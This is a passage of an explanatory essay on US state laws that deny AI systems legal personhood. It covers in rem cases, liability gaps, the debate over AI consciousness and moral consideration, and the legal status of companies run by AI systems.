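If a court cannot find a machine's owner, it can still deal with the machine without making it a legal person. American law lets the government or a creditor bring a case against an object, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), so that a court can decide who gets it even if the owner is absent or unknown. Such a case gives the object no rights. A court could perhaps treat the funds held by an anonymous AI agent in the same way.

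A ban on machine personhood does not by itself make anyone liable for the harm a machine causes. In the courier's case, the firm would still escape an employer's liability because the robot that replaced its employee cannot commit a wrong. Idaho's and Utah's statutes contain no rule about who pays, and the summary of Tennessee's on Legilist's *SB 837* mentions only definitions. Ohio's bill fills this gap with a liability clause that makes the owner or user responsible.

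### The case against

A contributor to The Regulatory Review calls the laws premature and too categorical, noting that Anthropic, an AI company, describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain". The objection is strongest against the Ohio and Missouri bills, which go beyond denying AI systems legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid anyone to recognise them as conscious or self-aware. Legislators can decide who may own a house, but they cannot determine by vote whether a machine is conscious.

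Researchers disagree about whether AI can be conscious. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems may soon have such a chance. The first claim reflects an ordinary attitude to risk, since people avoid hurting an animal when they are unsure whether it feels pain. The second is more open to dispute. Liebman also cites Georg Northoff and Steven Gouveia, who argue that AI lacks subjective experience, at least in its present form, and other researchers who think artificial consciousness may be possible by analogy with the brain. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium on research that could create machines able to suffer, which would avoid the question of their status.

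Even if Sebo and Long are right, moral consideration is different from legal personhood. Utah and Idaho punish cruelty to animals without treating animals as persons, and a state could one day restrict what people do to AI systems in the same way. Supporters of a ban can therefore answer that it leaves room for protection, though in Utah it is unclear how much. Utah's statute defines personhood as "rights and obligations", and Liebman asks whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not a right to own property. He favours the legal scholar Visa Kurki's theory that personhood is a bundle of separate entitlements and burdens, none of which is essential. Under that theory, a judge could not tell from a ban on personhood which parts of the bundle are forbidden.

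The difference between Idaho's wording and Utah's could also matter one day. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* distinguishes persons whom the law creates, such as companies, from persons whom it recognises, such as human beings. Idaho forbids only granting personhood to machines, while Utah also forbids recognising it. A Utah judge therefore could not recognise a machine as a person, even if convinced that it had the same claim to recognition as a human being.

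State laws that forbid machine personhood are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, so The Regulatory Review overstates the point when it says they close the question permanently. Their main drawback is that judges and towns cannot respond to new evidence while the laws stand, and legislators rarely hurry to repeal a popular law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, sued over Utah's law in January 2025, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally dictated legal conclusions to the courts. A judge dismissed the case that May without ruling on that argument.

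The remaining objection, from company law, is Linda Halsey's argument in *Why Idaho Should Revisit Its Prohibition of Personhood for AI* (2024) that the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies run by AI systems. Idaho's clause protecting companies probably covers them, because it preserves the kinds of entity that the state recognised before July 2022, including limited liability companies. But if a founder gave a program control of such a company and then resigned, as Shawn Bayern has proposed, a court would have to decide whether the defendant was a company or an AI system using a company's name. Ohio's bill would come closer to settling this by voiding any appointment of an AI system as a manager, but the company would then have nobody in charge, and its suppliers would be unsure who had signed their contracts.
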